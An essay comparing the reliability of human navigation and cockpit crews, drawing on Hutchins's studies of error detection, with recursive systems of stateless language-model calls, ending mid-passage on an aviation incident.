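# Human Crews and Recursive Systems of Stateless Model Copies: Which Differences Matter for Reliability

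## What is being compared: crews with something to lose and calls that remember nothing

Ship and aircraft crews get dependable results even though their members often make mistakes. In *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins observed navigation teams aboard large naval ships. Team members made errors at a surprisingly high rate, but the teams caught virtually all of them before they affected the final result.

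Some designers of artificial intelligence seek a similar effect from a very different arrangement. They split a hard question into small ones, start a new run of a language model (a program that answers or continues a piece of text) for each, and use further runs to combine the answers. They hope the final answer will be right even though any one run may be wrong.

A human crew and a recursive system of model copies both divide work into small jobs, rely on fallible workers, and pass results upward. They have little else in common. A sailor remembers yesterday's watch, will be aboard if the ship runs aground, can look out at the coast, holds a post, and may face an inquiry afterwards. A run of a language model has none of this unless somebody builds a substitute. Whether the substitutes are good enough depends on which of these things made the crew reliable, and that is not obvious.

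### One problem, done both ways

A crew is a small group of people with set jobs who run a vehicle together and are aboard it. Pilots who fly an aircraft from the ground are a borderline case. Crews form because some work is too much for one person. On the ships that Seifert and Hutchins observed, one navigator worked alone most of the time, but a team took over near port, where there is little room to manoeuvre and the calculations could be too much for any individual.

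In one exchange from their study, a ship lay directly west of a harbour entrance at noon, and someone asked a novice navigator how far west it should go to be back at 1600. The novice measured how far the ship could travel in an hour and marked off four of those lengths from the harbour entrance. A more experienced quartermaster, a sailor who specialises in navigation, was watching and objected that a ship due back at 1600 would not keep heading west until it reached that mark.

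The novice had solved a related problem, the greatest distance from which the ship could get home in four hours, and had left out the time it would take to get there. Suppose, using invented figures, that the ship makes 10 knots (nautical miles per hour) and is 12 miles out at noon. Getting home from there takes 1.2 hours, which leaves 2.8 hours to spare. The ship can sail west for half of that time, covering another 14 miles, and turn round 26 miles from harbour. The novice's mark would be 40 miles from harbour, and a ship that sailed to it would get home at 1848.

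The same problem can be given to a tree of model calls instead of a crew. A call is one run of a model on one input, and it ends when it returns its output. In a call tree, a call can hand subquestions to further calls, which may do the same. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) reduces the idea to two operations. "Call" pauses the current text and opens a new one that contains only the subquestion. "Return" sends back the answer and discards the working. The paused parent then continues with the answer added to its text. In the basic version, the parent does not keep the wording of the question it asked.

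For the harbour problem, the top call might split the arithmetic among three child calls without mentioning the harbour to any of them. The first would calculate that 12 miles takes 1.2 hours at 10 knots. The second would subtract that from four hours and halve the rest to get 1.4 hours, and the third would convert 1.4 hours at the same speed into 14 miles.

Suppose instead that the top call makes the novice's mistake and asks a child how far a ship goes in four hours at 10 knots. The child answers 40 miles, correctly. The only subquestion in the tree has a right answer and the result is still wrong, because the fault lies in the choice of question. On the ship, an experienced man was watching the chart. The tree has no such onlooker unless the designer has added a call for the purpose and supplied it with the original problem. (One of the variants in the same paper puts the original problem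 in front of every child. That would make a catch possible, though hardly certain.)

Designers divide the work for the same reason navies do. A model can attend to only a limited stretch of text at once, called its context window. Yang and colleagues prove that recursion gets around much of this limit, because any problem that a computer can solve has a recursive breakdown in which each call needs exponentially less text in view than a single continuous run would. The theorem assumes that every step is right, so it does not cover what happens when some steps are wrong, as is normal for the navigation team.

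### What a stateless call lacks, and what it keeps

The calls in such a tree are stateless, meaning that nothing carries over from one call to the next except what the system writes into the next input. Every call uses the same weights, the numbers fixed by training, so each starts with whatever the model learned about ships, tides and arithmetic. But it knows nothing about the current voyage beyond what its input contains. A human crew organized this way would consist of well-trained officers who each came on deck knowing nothing of the past hour, read one note, wrote another and left.

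Statelessness is a design choice that AI in general does not require. *Memory as Asset* (2026) describes systems that give agents (models set up to act over many steps) a lasting store of experience. It adds that most such stores stay with a single agent, so other agents don't have access to its experience.

Forgetting can also help. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of model on the same worked solutions. One read the entire running record, and the other read only the text of the current subproblem. On test problems from the same source as the training problems, the full-record models needed more examples but caught up. On solutions only modestly longer than those in training, their accuracy collapsed, while the isolated models stayed accurate. The full-record models had learned shortcuts, such as copying an intermediate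 value that happened to equal the final answer throughout the training set. The isolated models could not copy that value because they never received it. The paper's worked example is nested arithmetic, which is very different from bringing a ship into port, but the result shows that statelessness is not purely a handicap.

Passing only written text between calls also helps anyone who wants to trust the output, because a reviewer can in principle read everything that one part of the system passed to another, which isn't possible with a ship's crew.

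Some of the proposals also say that each call should use a human-imitating model, which is trained to give the answer that a particular person, or people in general, would give. The idealised version is HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), in which a simulated human answers questions by consulting further copies of the same arrangement. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), an early paper on training models with this kind of recursion, describes the target as tasks that an expert can break into parts but cannot solve directly.

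Captains are presumably cautious partly because they are aboard. A model trained on what captains say has nothing at risk, but it might still reproduce their cautious wording, and perhaps their cautious choices. It might just as well reproduce the mistakes that captains typically make.

Call trees in practical use need not simulate humans. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) notes that many agents already split a problem across several model calls, often following a workflow that engineers designed in advance, and that newer methods let the model decide when to make another call. The experiments in the paper that set out "call" and "return" used logic puzzles and a miniature version of the board game Go. Findings from such systems are directly relevant to call trees but only indirectly relevant to simulated humans.

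### Errors made and errors delivered

A component error is a mistake by one crew member or one model call, and an output error is a mistake in the system's final result. The rate of output errors can be much higher or much lower than the rate of component errors.

Suppose a task needs 100 calls, each with a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and a single wrong answer spoils the result. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 calls are right is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent, so the output is wrong about 63 per cent of the time. If three calls answer each subquestion and the majority answer is used, a step goes wrong only when at least two of the three calls are wrong. That happens about three times in ten thousand, which lowers the output error rate to roughly 3 per cent.

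The improvement depends on the three calls failing independently. If all three misread the question for the same reason, they will agree on the wrong answer and it will win the vote. This is a shared error, a mistake that several crew members or calls make for the same reason, so their agreement is not evidence that they are right. Crews can make shared errors too, but their members are different people with different training and vantage points, whereas every call to one model runs the same weights.

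### Five differences

A crew has five features that a bare call tree lacks: persistent memory, personal stakes, physical feedback, fixed roles and accountability. Each could plausibly explain why crews are reliable.

Persistent memory lets people recognise problems they have met before. Seifert and Hutchins describe the expert in the harbour exchange as reconstructing how the novice had reasoned, which is easier for someone who knows the task. But much of what a crew knows is held in external memory, the notes, instruments and files that anyone on the bridge can consult. Hutchins is known for the view that thinking is spread across people, tools and shared practices. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) applies this view to language models, arguing that what an agent can know and remember depends on the surrounding system as well as on the weights. If so, having no memory of earlier calls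 may be less of a disadvantage than it seems when a model call has good notes to read.

A personal stake is what a member stands to lose or gain from the outcome, including life, livelihood and reputation. Danger may keep people alert and give them a reason to speak up, but it may also make them hurry, and a junior officer with a career to protect may keep quiet. According to *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025), incentives in a firm come from contracts, the visibility of the task and the balance of risk and reward, while those in a system of agents come from a reward function, a score that the designers specify. Such a score can shape how a model behaves, but it does not give the model a job or a life to lose over any single answer.

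Crews also get physical feedback, which can contradict a belief without anyone asking for it, as when a ship is late despite what the chart indicated. A call tree gets a reading from an instrument only if some call queries it, and a call that misunderstands the situation may have no reason to. Hutchins's key hypothesis in *Robust Embodied Navigation*, a page about his video recordings of navigators, is that a team's ability to cope with disturbances comes partly from how its members use their bodies in the work.

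Fixed roles settle in advance who does a job and who checks it. They can support monitoring (watching a colleague's work) and challenging (speaking up when it looks wrong). Designers can also assign roles in a call tree by adding a sentence to each call's input, but these roles tend not to be permanent. *Relic* (2026) finds that teams of agents still coordinate largely through temporary conversations, manually assigned roles and procedures that they work out anew in each run, with little that permanently assigns responsibility and review.

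Accountability means being identifiable afterwards as the one who must explain an act and bear its consequences. Software can provide identifiability fairly easily, since a log can record which call produced which answer. Xian and colleagues use "accountability" in roughly this narrower sense when they compare designs by which agent accounts for a failed use of a tool. The consequences, however, fall on whoever built or ran the system. For a person, expecting to have to explain their work may lead them to do it better or to hide mistakes, so the effect of accountability is not clear in advance.

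### A test for each difference

Listing differences is easy, and most of them could turn out to be irrelevant. Three questions sort them:

1. Does the crew's reliability depend on this feature?
2. Does the call tree lack it?
3. Can something else do its job?

A feature is a standing reason to distrust call trees only if the answers to the first two questions are yes and the answer to the third is no. If the third answer is yes, the feature is something for the designer to build. If the first answer is no, the tree's lack of the feature is harmless, even if a crew without it would look strange.

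The first question is hard to answer because the features usually occur together on a real ship. The captain usually has the longest memory, the highest rank and the most to account for. Cases in which one or two features change while the rest stay the same are therefore more informative than any number of well-run ordinary voyages. On the second question, it would be a mistake to judge all call trees by the barest one. On the third, resemblance to a crew proves nothing, so labelling a call "captain" is justified only if it reduces output errors.

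Hardly any research compares crews with call trees directly. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) observe that people largely design teams of language models by rules of thumb, often drawn from human organisations. They instead compare these teams with networks of computers. Their first experiment measured how much faster teams of one to five agents running the same model finished a set of coding tasks, whereas a researcher studying crews would have wanted to know how many mistakes got through.

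Xian and colleagues come closer. They take principles such as preoccupation with failure and deference to expertise over rank from research on organisations that run dangerous operations with very few accidents, and sketch how to build these principles into agents that write code. They call their account preliminary and warn that a system of agents cannot simply adopt the structure of the organisation it emulates, partly because the agents have no bodies or human history.

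The evidence therefore comes in two sets that seldom overlap. Evidence about what crews depend on has to come from studies of ship bridges and cockpits, while evidence about what can replace it has to come largely from people and programs working on puzzles, where a wrong answer is easy to spot. Applying a finding from one set to the other is always an inference, and a shaky one for jobs like the novice's, where the first unmistakable sign of a wrong answer may be that a ship is not back by 1600.

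## A navy navigation team bringing a ship into harbour

*Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) describes how sailors navigate from the bridge of a US Navy ship. When the project began in 1984, Hutchins was a civilian psychologist at a Navy laboratory in San Diego, with long experience of navigating racing yachts. He meant to study how individuals think while they work, and realised only after his first period at sea how much of the thinking was spread across the team. The names of the ship, USS *Palau*, and the sailors are pseudonyms, but he transcribed the conversations from audio recordings of real events.

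A navigation team has all five crew features, so this example alone can't show which of them matters. It is useful because the sailors pass numbers to each other aloud and on paper, which lets an observer trace a mistake from the sailor who made it to the sailor who caught it.

### One position fix, step by step

Near land, the team must repeatedly work out where the ship is. Navigators call each result a fix. On the *Palau*, a helicopter transport that Hutchins observed in San Diego harbour, a team of up to ten people usually produced a fix every three minutes, according to *Review Symposium* (Keller and Bazerman, 1996), a set of reviews of Hutchins's book.

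A fix starts with bearings. A bearing is the direction from the ship to a landmark, in degrees clockwise from north, so a lighthouse due east bears 090. Two bearing takers stand outside, one on each side of the ship. At a moment announced over the intercom, they sight three landmarks the team has already chosen. Each bearing taker lines up a telescopic sight on a landmark and reads the bearing off a scale. The scale takes its north from the ship's gyrocompass, which finds north with a spinning wheel instead of a magnet.

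The bearing takers report their numbers over the intercom to a recorder on the bridge, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud. The plotter sets each number on a kind of protractor and draws a line on the chart through the landmark in that direction. The ship must be somewhere on each line, so it should be where the lines cross. Meanwhile another sailor measures the water depth, which should match the depth the chart shows at that spot. From time to time the team compares the result with radar, satellite data and dead reckoning, which is an estimate from the ship's last known position, course and speed.

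The navigator and an assistant supervise. The finished plot supports the conning officer, who is responsible for the ship's movements. The team has turned three numbers into a mark on a chart, which the conning officer can act on without having heard the numbers.

The three-minute rhythm also makes some of the arithmetic easier. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of a 1990 chapter by Hutchins, describes a rule for finding the ship's speed. The navigator measures how many yards the ship has covered in three minutes and divides by 100 to get its speed in knots. A ship that has covered 1,000 yards is making about 10 knots.

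So far the routine is much like a call tree, in that a bearing taker answers one small question and passes up a number. According to Keller and Bazerman, nobody is aware of everything going on at any moment, and even the navigator, who knows every job, works mainly by inspecting the charts and logs. Much of the memory that a fix requires is therefore on paper.

### How often things go wrong

Seifert and Hutchins watched these teams at work on several ships during real operations. They took notes throughout, made extensive audio recordings on two ships, and recorded sound and video on another. They found the errors only by examining what individual members had done, because the finished plots showed no sign of them.

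*Learning from Error* gives no counts. "Surprisingly high" and "virtually all" are the researchers' own summaries, and they can't be converted into the component and output error rates that a designer of call trees would want. The paper also has no failing team to compare with the successful ones. The researchers observed the errors and the catches, but their explanation of why the catching worked is an interpretation, though one from people who knew the job well.

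The team makes so many mistakes partly because it trains its own replacements, as experienced sailors keep leaving and novices keep arriving. A school can teach the individual skills, but people generally learn to work together only by doing the work, so the team has to produce good position fixes while some of its members are still learning how. The comparison with a call tree is inexact here, because a model's calls do not include beginners who will improve with practice.

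From the errors that members caught, Seifert and Hutchins conclude that detection requires four things:

- **Access.** Somebody must be able to see or hear the error, or some sign of it.
- **Knowledge or expectation.** That person must know how the process works or what the result should look like, or nothing will seem odd.
- **Attention.** They must be comparing what happens with what they expect.
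- **Perspective.** People who think about the same thing in different ways notice different faults in it.

The quartermaster who stopped the novice in the harbour exchange met all four conditions. He could see the chart, knew the job, and was watching. He was also thinking about when the ship would be back, whereas the novice was thinking about how far it could go.

Access is the condition that a bare call tree most obviously lacks, because the parent never receives a child's working. Knowledge is less of a problem, since identical calls are as well equipped for each other's jobs as for their own. But because they are identical, they are less likely to differ in perspective.

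### What the third line is for

Navy teams take three bearings to fix a ship's position. Two are enough to give a position, but two lines that are not parallel always cross, even when one is wrong, so teams use a third to check them. Three perfect bearings would meet at a point, and ordinary ones form a small triangle. A large triangle means there has been a human or equipment error. Seifert and Hutchins describe the plotting procedure as designed to detect error.

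In an invented example, a landmark lies 2 nautical miles due north of the ship, and the bearing taker reports 010 instead of 000. The plotter's line still passes through the landmark but is rotated by 10 degrees, so it misses the ship by 2 × sin 10°, or about 0.35 nautical miles (roughly 700 yards). If the bearings to the other two landmarks, 060 and 120, are correct, their lines cross at the ship. The three lines then form a triangle with one corner at the ship and the others 0.37 and 0.45 miles away. If the team had taken only the faulty bearing and the one at 060, the two lines would have crossed at a single point 0.45 miles from the ship, and nothing on the chart would have revealed the error.

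The team cannot tell from the triangle which of the three bearings is wrong, and a plotter who simply marked the middle would be about a quarter of a mile out. To find the wrong bearing, the team needs more information, such as a fresh round of bearings, the depth of the water, or the position predicted from the previous fix. The error could also have quite different causes. A school text from Maritime SA lists, among others, a misidentified landmark, a plotting mistake, and a compass error that is unknown or wrongly applied.

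A compass error is especially relevant to the comparison with model copies because it is a shared error. Both bearing takers read scales driven by one gyrocompass, so if it is 10 degrees out, every bearing is 10 degrees out in the same direction. A vote among three sailors who all took the bearing of one lighthouse would not expose the error, but taking the bearings of three different landmarks usually would.

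If three landmarks lie 2 miles away on bearings of 000, 120 and 240, a 10-degree error common to all three bearings shifts each line by 0.35 miles, and the lines form a triangle with sides of 1.2 miles, which no plotter could overlook. Burch's *Notes on Bearing Fix Accuracy* shows that the centre of this triangle is still the correct position, because the errors cancel when the landmarks are evenly spread. When the landmarks are only 60 degrees apart, the true position falls outside the triangle. At the same distance, the triangle's sides would be only 0.4 miles, a third as long, but the fix would be much worse because the centre would be 0.46 miles from the ship.

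The check fails completely if the ship and all three landmarks lie on a single circle. A compass error that shifts every bearing by the same amount leaves the angles between the landmarks correct. By the inscribed angle theorem, the two faulty lines from any pair of landmarks therefore cross on the circle that passes through those landmarks and the ship. Normally each pair has its own circle, so the three crossings fall in different places and form a triangle. When all the pairs share one circle, the three faulty lines meet at one point, which looks to the plotter like a perfect fix. On a circle 2 miles across, a 10-degree error puts that point 0.35 miles from the ship.

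A wide triangle is a good reason to suspect an error, but a small one is weaker evidence of an accurate position than it looks, even when the compass is sound. Swift points out in the *Journal of Navigation* that the ship is inside the triangle at most 25 per cent of the time. If each line is equally likely to miss the ship on either side, there are eight equally likely combinations of misses, and only two of them leave the ship inside the triangle.

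Navigators have long used the effect deliberately. Advice to new navigators from the U.S. Naval Institute (1917) recommends checking the gyrocompass against the sun or, when there is no sun, by plotting the bearings of three charted objects. Ships can also carry two compasses of different types. *Azimuths and Amplitudes*, a chapter of a US government manual, explains that such compasses depend on different physical principles and do not share the same faults, so when they agree there is almost certainly no error. In *The Technology of Team Navigation*, a thread on a mariners' forum, a former navy watchkeeper recalls that a second team plotted the ship's position by radar at the same time, partly for comparison and partly as a backup in case visibility failed. Each of these checks adds something that goes wrong for different reasons, unlike a third sailor posted at the same scale.

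The triangle works without long memory, high rank or personal danger. A plotter who came on watch a minute ago sees the same triangle as one who has been there all day. It does require a set of questions with different answers that must fit together, and a designer can try to build that into a call tree. The designer could have three calls compute different quantities that constrain one another, instead of having all three compute the same quantity. For example, one call could divide two numbers and another could multiply the result back.

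Physical feedback from the coast also requires landmarks whose true positions somebody has established. Bruno Latour, a sociologist of science who reviewed Hutchins's book, argues that Hutchins takes this too much for granted. He says that the landmarks at the harbour mouth are there because of the map, and that the same body of engineers and cartographers provided both. The feedback is thus partly the product of earlier work that made coast and chart comparable. Nobody has done equivalent work for many of the questions people would like to put to a call tree.

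### Who is in a position to notice

When the triangle is wide, the plotter knows that something is wrong. Finding the error takes someone who knows how bearings go wrong, and on these ships the plotter usually does. Novices start with the simplest jobs, gathering readings, and move on to processing them. The data pass through the jobs in the same order, so a sailor who receives a bad number has usually already held the post that produced it. Seifert and Hutchins stress that such teams need not work this way and that nobody seems to have planned it. A navy could presumably change the order of promotion and lose this benefit without knowing it had existed.

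A plotter who distrusts a bearing can ask for another without working out what went wrong, and the position fix will be just as good. Diagnosis matters more for the next voyage, because a novice who understands the mistake is less likely to repeat it. In practice, corrections often teach poorly because the person who spots an error has his own job to do and may have time only to complain or urge the other person to do better. Still, others within earshot can learn from a correction meant for someone else.

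This somewhat narrows the case for persistent memory. A sailor's memory of earlier posts helps the team interpret faulty data, and his memory of being corrected reduces future errors. A model call has something like the first benefit, as far as training has supplied it, but not the second. If a call misreads a question today, a later call will be as likely to misread it tomorrow, unless someone retrains the model or puts a warning into its input.

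Members noticed many errors simply because they were watching the people around them. Each was responsible for his own job, but also seemed to take responsibility for any part of the process he could help with. Seifert and Hutchins call the limit of what a member can see or hear of the others' work the "horizon of observation". A wider horizon gives members more chances to notice a mistake. According to AcaWiki, the 1990 chapter also reports that the real division of labour looked very little like the nominal one, because people often helped one another with their tasks. Fixed roles get each job done on time, but part of the team's reliability comes from members paying attention to work outside their own roles.

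Open communication has drawbacks, because a team member who can hear everything has more to distract him. A heavy workload may also make the team less reliable, since people under stress make more mistakes and have less attention for catching anyone else's. In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins reports computer simulations of groups of simple neural networks in which more communication was not always better. One plausible reason is that people who hear a colleague's first guess before looking for themselves may agree with it because they heard it, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that the guess is right.

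Some ships have an evaluator, a qualified navigator who takes no part in the calculations but monitors how the others perform them and whether the result is any good. Seifert and Hutchins think that without an evaluator, the team would not reliably pay attention to how well the computed answer fits the physical world. They see the same arrangement in a ship's captain and the senior captain in an airliner's cockpit, who are there more to monitor the task than to perform it.

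Assigning someone as an evaluator leaves the team with one fewer skilled person to do the calculations, and the team may find an error later than if it checked during the calculation. If the evaluator helped with the calculations instead, the team might make fewer errors but miss more of them. Seifert and Hutchins know of no way to quantify this trade-off.

A designer can easily add a checking call that, like an evaluator on a ship's bridge, takes no part in the work it checks. It is harder to give that call a way to compare the work with the world, as the evaluator can by looking out of the window. A checking call that reads only what other calls have written can find contradictions in the text, but there may be none if every call started from the same false reading.

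### Looking at the landmark and missing the error

The bearing takers have the team's most direct contact with the outside world, since they stand in the open and look straight at the landmarks. Yet Seifert and Hutchins found that they often failed to catch errors they could have recognised, which suggests that exposure to physical feedback is not enough to make people good at catching bad bearings.

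A bearing taker can miss an obvious error because he may think of a bearing as only three digits on a scale, an outlook the researchers compare to that of a meter reader. Suppose a ship is heading north, with a tower off to the right at a bearing of 081, and the bearing taker misreads the scale and reports 181. That would put the tower almost directly behind the ship. He is looking at the tower as he speaks, so he would know at once that 181 was wrong if he thought of it as a direction. But as a string of digits it looks no worse than 081, so the error passes to the recorder and then to the plotter. The mistake becomes obvious when the plotter has to turn the digits back into a direction to draw the line.

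The sailor sighting a landmark can miss an error that the sailor plotting the chart will catch. Physical feedback helps only when someone has an expectation that it can contradict. At the other extreme, Keller and Bazerman describe experienced navigators who know charts and positions so well that they physically sense the ship's movement and can feel when there is an error somewhere in the readings and calculations. The bearing takers, who are at the start of the career path, presumably haven't developed this sense yet.

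The bearing takers had these lapses even though they shared the ship's fate. Seifert and Hutchins say that bearing takers know what the numbers are for but have little motivation to think about what the numbers mean. Having a personal stake in the voyage evidently did not make them do so. It may still have made the team as a whole more careful, but we can't tell from this study, because everyone on these ships had such a stake.

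Seifert and Hutchins suggest changing the bearing taker's display, which showed only part of the compass scale. A display of the full 360 degrees would remind him that the number is a direction, and he could then judge whether it was plausible. They also warn that a bearing taker who knows roughly what the reading should be may start to see what he expects. His view of the number would then be less independent of the plotter's, which would remove some of the value of having two people handle it. Designers of call trees face a similar choice when they decide how much of the original problem to show each call. A call that is given the purpose of its subquestion can reject an absurd answer, but it can also bias its answer towards the one that the parent's request seems to favour.

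### When the gyrocompass failed

The ordinary routine depends on working equipment. *Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) examines an incident in which an engineering breakdown disabled a large ship's gyrocompass as the ship entered harbour. The team still had to fix the ship's position, but the procedure everyone knew no longer worked.

A team in this situation can still take bearings, but each one now requires arithmetic that the job had not needed before. The bearing takers can measure the angle between the ship's bow and a landmark. To turn that angle into a true bearing, somebody must add the ship's heading by magnetic compass, then correct for the magnetism of the ship itself (deviation) and for the difference between magnetic and true north (variation). With invented figures, a landmark 45 degrees to the right of the bow, a compass heading of 020, a deviation of 2 degrees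 east and a variation of 12 degrees east give a true bearing of 45 + 20 + 2 + 12, or 079. That is three additions for each landmark and nine for each three-landmark fix.

If the team sights all three landmarks at the same moment, the heading and the two corrections are the same for each. Someone can add those three numbers once, get 034, and then add each landmark's angle to it, which cuts nine additions to five. But a slip in the common sum puts the same error into all three bearings, as a faulty gyrocompass would. The triangle on the chart would usually expose this error, for the reasons already given.

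Hutchins describes a rather chaotic search in which the team tried different ways of doing the calculation and sharing it out before settling into an efficient and stable new routine. Looking back, he judges the routine to be just the sort of solution one would hope a designer could produce. Some parts of it came from conscious reflection, while others, particularly who did which piece of the thinking, came from individuals adjusting to what their own task seemed to demand at that moment.

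A plotter might find a sum too long to do in his head and ask the recorder for part of it. After a few rounds, the recorder might have that part ready before the plotter asks. They would then have divided the calculation between them, although neither proposed a new procedure and each only made the next minute's work easier.

Hutchins also concludes that the organisation itself clearly discovered the solution before any of the participants did. This inference is bolder than the rest. Recordings can show who said and did what, in what order, and that the disorder gave way to a pattern. They are much weaker evidence that nobody had the solution in mind. A sailor may have seen a better arrangement and steered towards it without announcing it, particularly as the ship was moving through a harbour and there was no time to talk. The incident also involved only one team on one day, so we can't tell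 how often other teams would manage as well, or what would have happened if the recorder had never worked as a plotter.

Even on a more cautious reading, the team recovered without an outside designer and, at least in part, without a plan. To do so, it needed members who stayed at their posts from one fix to the next, who could tell when a colleague was struggling, and who were free to take on work that was not officially theirs. Keller and Bazerman note that the improvised procedures quickly became a new routine. They argue that military discipline does not fully explain how people fit themselves into such a system, since teams navigate in similar ways on commercial ships and yachts.

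A call tree could plan a response to a lost instrument, but this would depend on its top call detecting the loss and dividing the problem differently. Adapting without a plan is harder to reproduce with stateless calls. If a call took over part of a sum during one fix, it would leave no record of the change, and its successor would begin the next fix with the original instructions. Some other call would have to detect the new arrangement and write it down. If Hutchins is right about the ship, nobody on board could have described the new division of labour until it was already working.

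## How an airline cockpit remembers its landing speeds

Airline pilots preparing to land follow a routine that regulations and company policy fix almost completely, whereas the sailors who lost their gyrocompass had to invent theirs while the ship was moving. The fixed routine makes it easier to see where the pilots keep their information. *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (Hutchins, 1995) traces a small set of numbers through the cockpit of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized jet with two pilots.

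By then Hutchins had watched more than 100 airline flights from the cockpit and held a commercial pilot's licence. His account is a tidied composite of an airline's operations manual and what he had seen crews do, rather than a record of one flight. It explains how the system works when it succeeds and contains no error counts, though he says he never saw a crew fail to work out and set these speeds.

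### Why the speeds depend on weight

Designers shape an airliner's wing for fast flight, but the aircraft has to land slowly. Pilots therefore extend slats from the front of the wing and flaps from the back, which enlarge it and let it carry the aircraft at lower speeds. Each setting has a speed below which the wing stalls, or abruptly stops holding the aircraft up. The minimum manoeuvring speed for that setting is somewhat higher, to leave a safe margin.

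Pilots can't fully extend the flaps and slats early, because fast air strains them. They have to extend them in stages, each close to the right speed. They also need a landing speed that is fast enough to keep control and slow enough to stop on the runway.

All these speeds depend on the aircraft's weight. Lift grows with the square of speed, so the speeds rise roughly with the square root of the weight, and the crew needs a new set for every landing.

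### From the weight display to the spoken call

About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while the workload is still light, the monitoring pilot (the one not at the controls) reads the aircraft's weight from a display on the centre panel. In Hutchins's illustrations it is 121,600 pounds. The pilot opens a booklet of printed cards, usually one for every 2,000 pounds, to the card for 122,000. That card gives minimum speeds of 227 knots with nothing extended, 177 with the slats out and 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees, and a landing speed of 128 with the flaps at 40. Each card shows the speeds for its weight, so a pilot who picks the right card gets the right speeds without calculating anything.

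The monitoring pilot puts the card where both can see it and reads the speeds aloud, and the flying pilot repeats them. Each pilot slides four small markers, called speed bugs, around the rim of their own airspeed dial to 227, 177, 152 and 128. A fifth, orange marker inside the instrument shows the target speed given to the automatic systems.

Ten to fifteen minutes later the aircraft begins to slow down. As the needle nears the marker at 227, the flying pilot calls for the slats, and the monitoring pilot moves a lever to the matching label. As the needle nears the next markers, they extend the flaps in the same way. At 500 feet the monitoring pilot makes a call such as "Five hundred feet, plus four, seven down", which means the aircraft is four knots above the target speed and descending at 700 feet a minute. Once the flaps reach their final setting, the monitoring pilot also speaks up whenever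 the speed is more than five knots off target.

### A glance instead of a sum

The flying pilot only has to see whether the needle lines up with the orange marker. Without the marker, the pilot would have to recall the target speed, read the needle's position as a number and compare the two, all while keeping the aircraft lined up with the runway.

The base of the orange marker is about ten knots wide on the part of the scale used for landing. If the needle points at any part of it, the aircraft is within five knots of its target, and the monitoring pilot can see this without subtracting. An engineer told Hutchins that the specification for the Boeing 757 and 767 instrument does not state this width. The designers wanted a marker that was easy to find and never hid more than one large tick on the scale, and the pilots discovered for themselves that they could use its width to check their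 speed.

The spoken call saves more effort. A pilot flying the last part of an approach has a lot to look at and less to listen to, so the monitoring pilot reports the needle's position in a few words.

Hutchins concludes that the markers let the crew get the same result by doing an easier task, without improving either pilot's memory. He says the cockpit as a whole, pilots and instruments together, remembers the speeds. One can object to the word "remembers", since a marker has no effect until somebody looks at it. Even if the word is wrong, both pilots could forget all four numbers after setting the markers and still extend the flaps on time.

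The same speeds exist in several places at once, and Hutchins distinguishes these by how long they last:

| Where the speeds are | How long they last | A way for them to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Booklet of cards | The aircraft's working life | A pilot opens the wrong page |
| The card on display | The rest of the flight | It matches a weight that is wrong |
| Spoken numbers | Only while someone is speaking | The listener mishears |
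| Markers on the dials | This approach | A pilot sets one to the wrong number |
| The pilots' own memories | Unknown | An interruption, or a similar number |

Human memory is the least dependable of the lasting stores. Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes examined a random sample of 1,299 aviation incident reports and found that 75 of them, about 6 per cent, described memory failures by pilots. They attribute these to the normal workings of memory in familiar routines and not to a lack of expertise. (People choose what to report, so the figure can't be turned into a failure rate per flight.)

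A lack of lasting memory does not by itself disqualify a component. A third pilot could take over a seat halfway through the descent, knowing nothing of the past half hour, and carry on using what is in the cockpit. The card shows the weight and the speeds, the dial shows how close the aircraft is to the next change, and the lever shows how the wing is set. The pilot would need the right training, because the markers have no labels and only a trained person knows which wing setting belongs to which stretch of the dial. A stateless call with a good written input is in much the same position.

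In *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)* (2015), Roth, Mavin and Munro object that this kind of analysis leaves out the practised bodily sequences, each movement leading to the next, that make up a considerable part of flying. These sequences are noticeable when pilots fly more than one type of aircraft and a sequence learned in one cockpit starts up in another. This kind of knowledge can't be written on a card. In their example, though, the habit starts in the wrong cockpit, so a component without it may do this particular task no worse.

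### Two dials, one card

Before landing, each pilot checks the markers on both dials against each other and against the card, then confirms aloud that they are "set and cross-checked". This is a good way to catch slips of the hand, the most common of which is probably swapping digits, such as setting 125 instead of 152. Two pilots are unlikely to make the same swap, so the dials will disagree. The card will then show which is right, whereas the navy plotter looking at a wide triangle had nothing to show where the error was.

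The check is much weaker against a wrong card. Suppose the monitoring pilot misreads 121,600 pounds as 101,600 and opens the booklet at 102,000. By the square-root rule, the landing speed on that card would be about 117 knots instead of 128. Both pilots would set 117, the dials would match each other and the card, and the aircraft would arrive 11 knots too slow. To find the error, somebody would have to compare the weight on the card with the weight on the display. Hutchins points out that the display is only a few inches above the card's usual place, so the comparison is easy, but it is not compulsory.

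*Performance Data Errors in Air Carrier Operations* (Berman, Dismukes and Jobe, 2012) describes a crew that used the speed card for 270,000 pounds when the aircraft weighed 370,000, and discovered on take-off that it climbed poorly. The paper found that many checks on such data fail because they all use the same source.

Pilots can also say the words without doing the check. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) reports that Berman watched 60 airline flights and recorded 899 departures from prescribed procedures, of which the crews caught or discussed only 18 per cent. Answering a checklist item without looking at it was one of the two most common checklist lapses. Pilots left out a required verification 113 times, and the crew caught the omission once. Berman deliberately recorded even trivial lapses, and about nine in ten of those whose outcomes the researchers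 assessed had no visible consequence. Still, the lapses make the cockpit, which Hutchins calls surprisingly redundant, less redundant in everyday practice than it would be if crews followed the manual.

### Storing a value and knowing when to doubt it

Storing a value and recognizing when to doubt it are different abilities. A marker on a dial keeps a value unchanged very reliably, but it cannot detect when some other fact makes that value unlikely to be right.

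BEA's *Serious incident on 22 May 2015 at Paris* (2019), a report by the French air safety investigator, describes a case in which the two diverged. The crew of an Air France Boeing 777 freighter about to leave for Mexico City needed take-off speeds, which also depend on weight. Each pilot had a tool to calculate them instead of a card.

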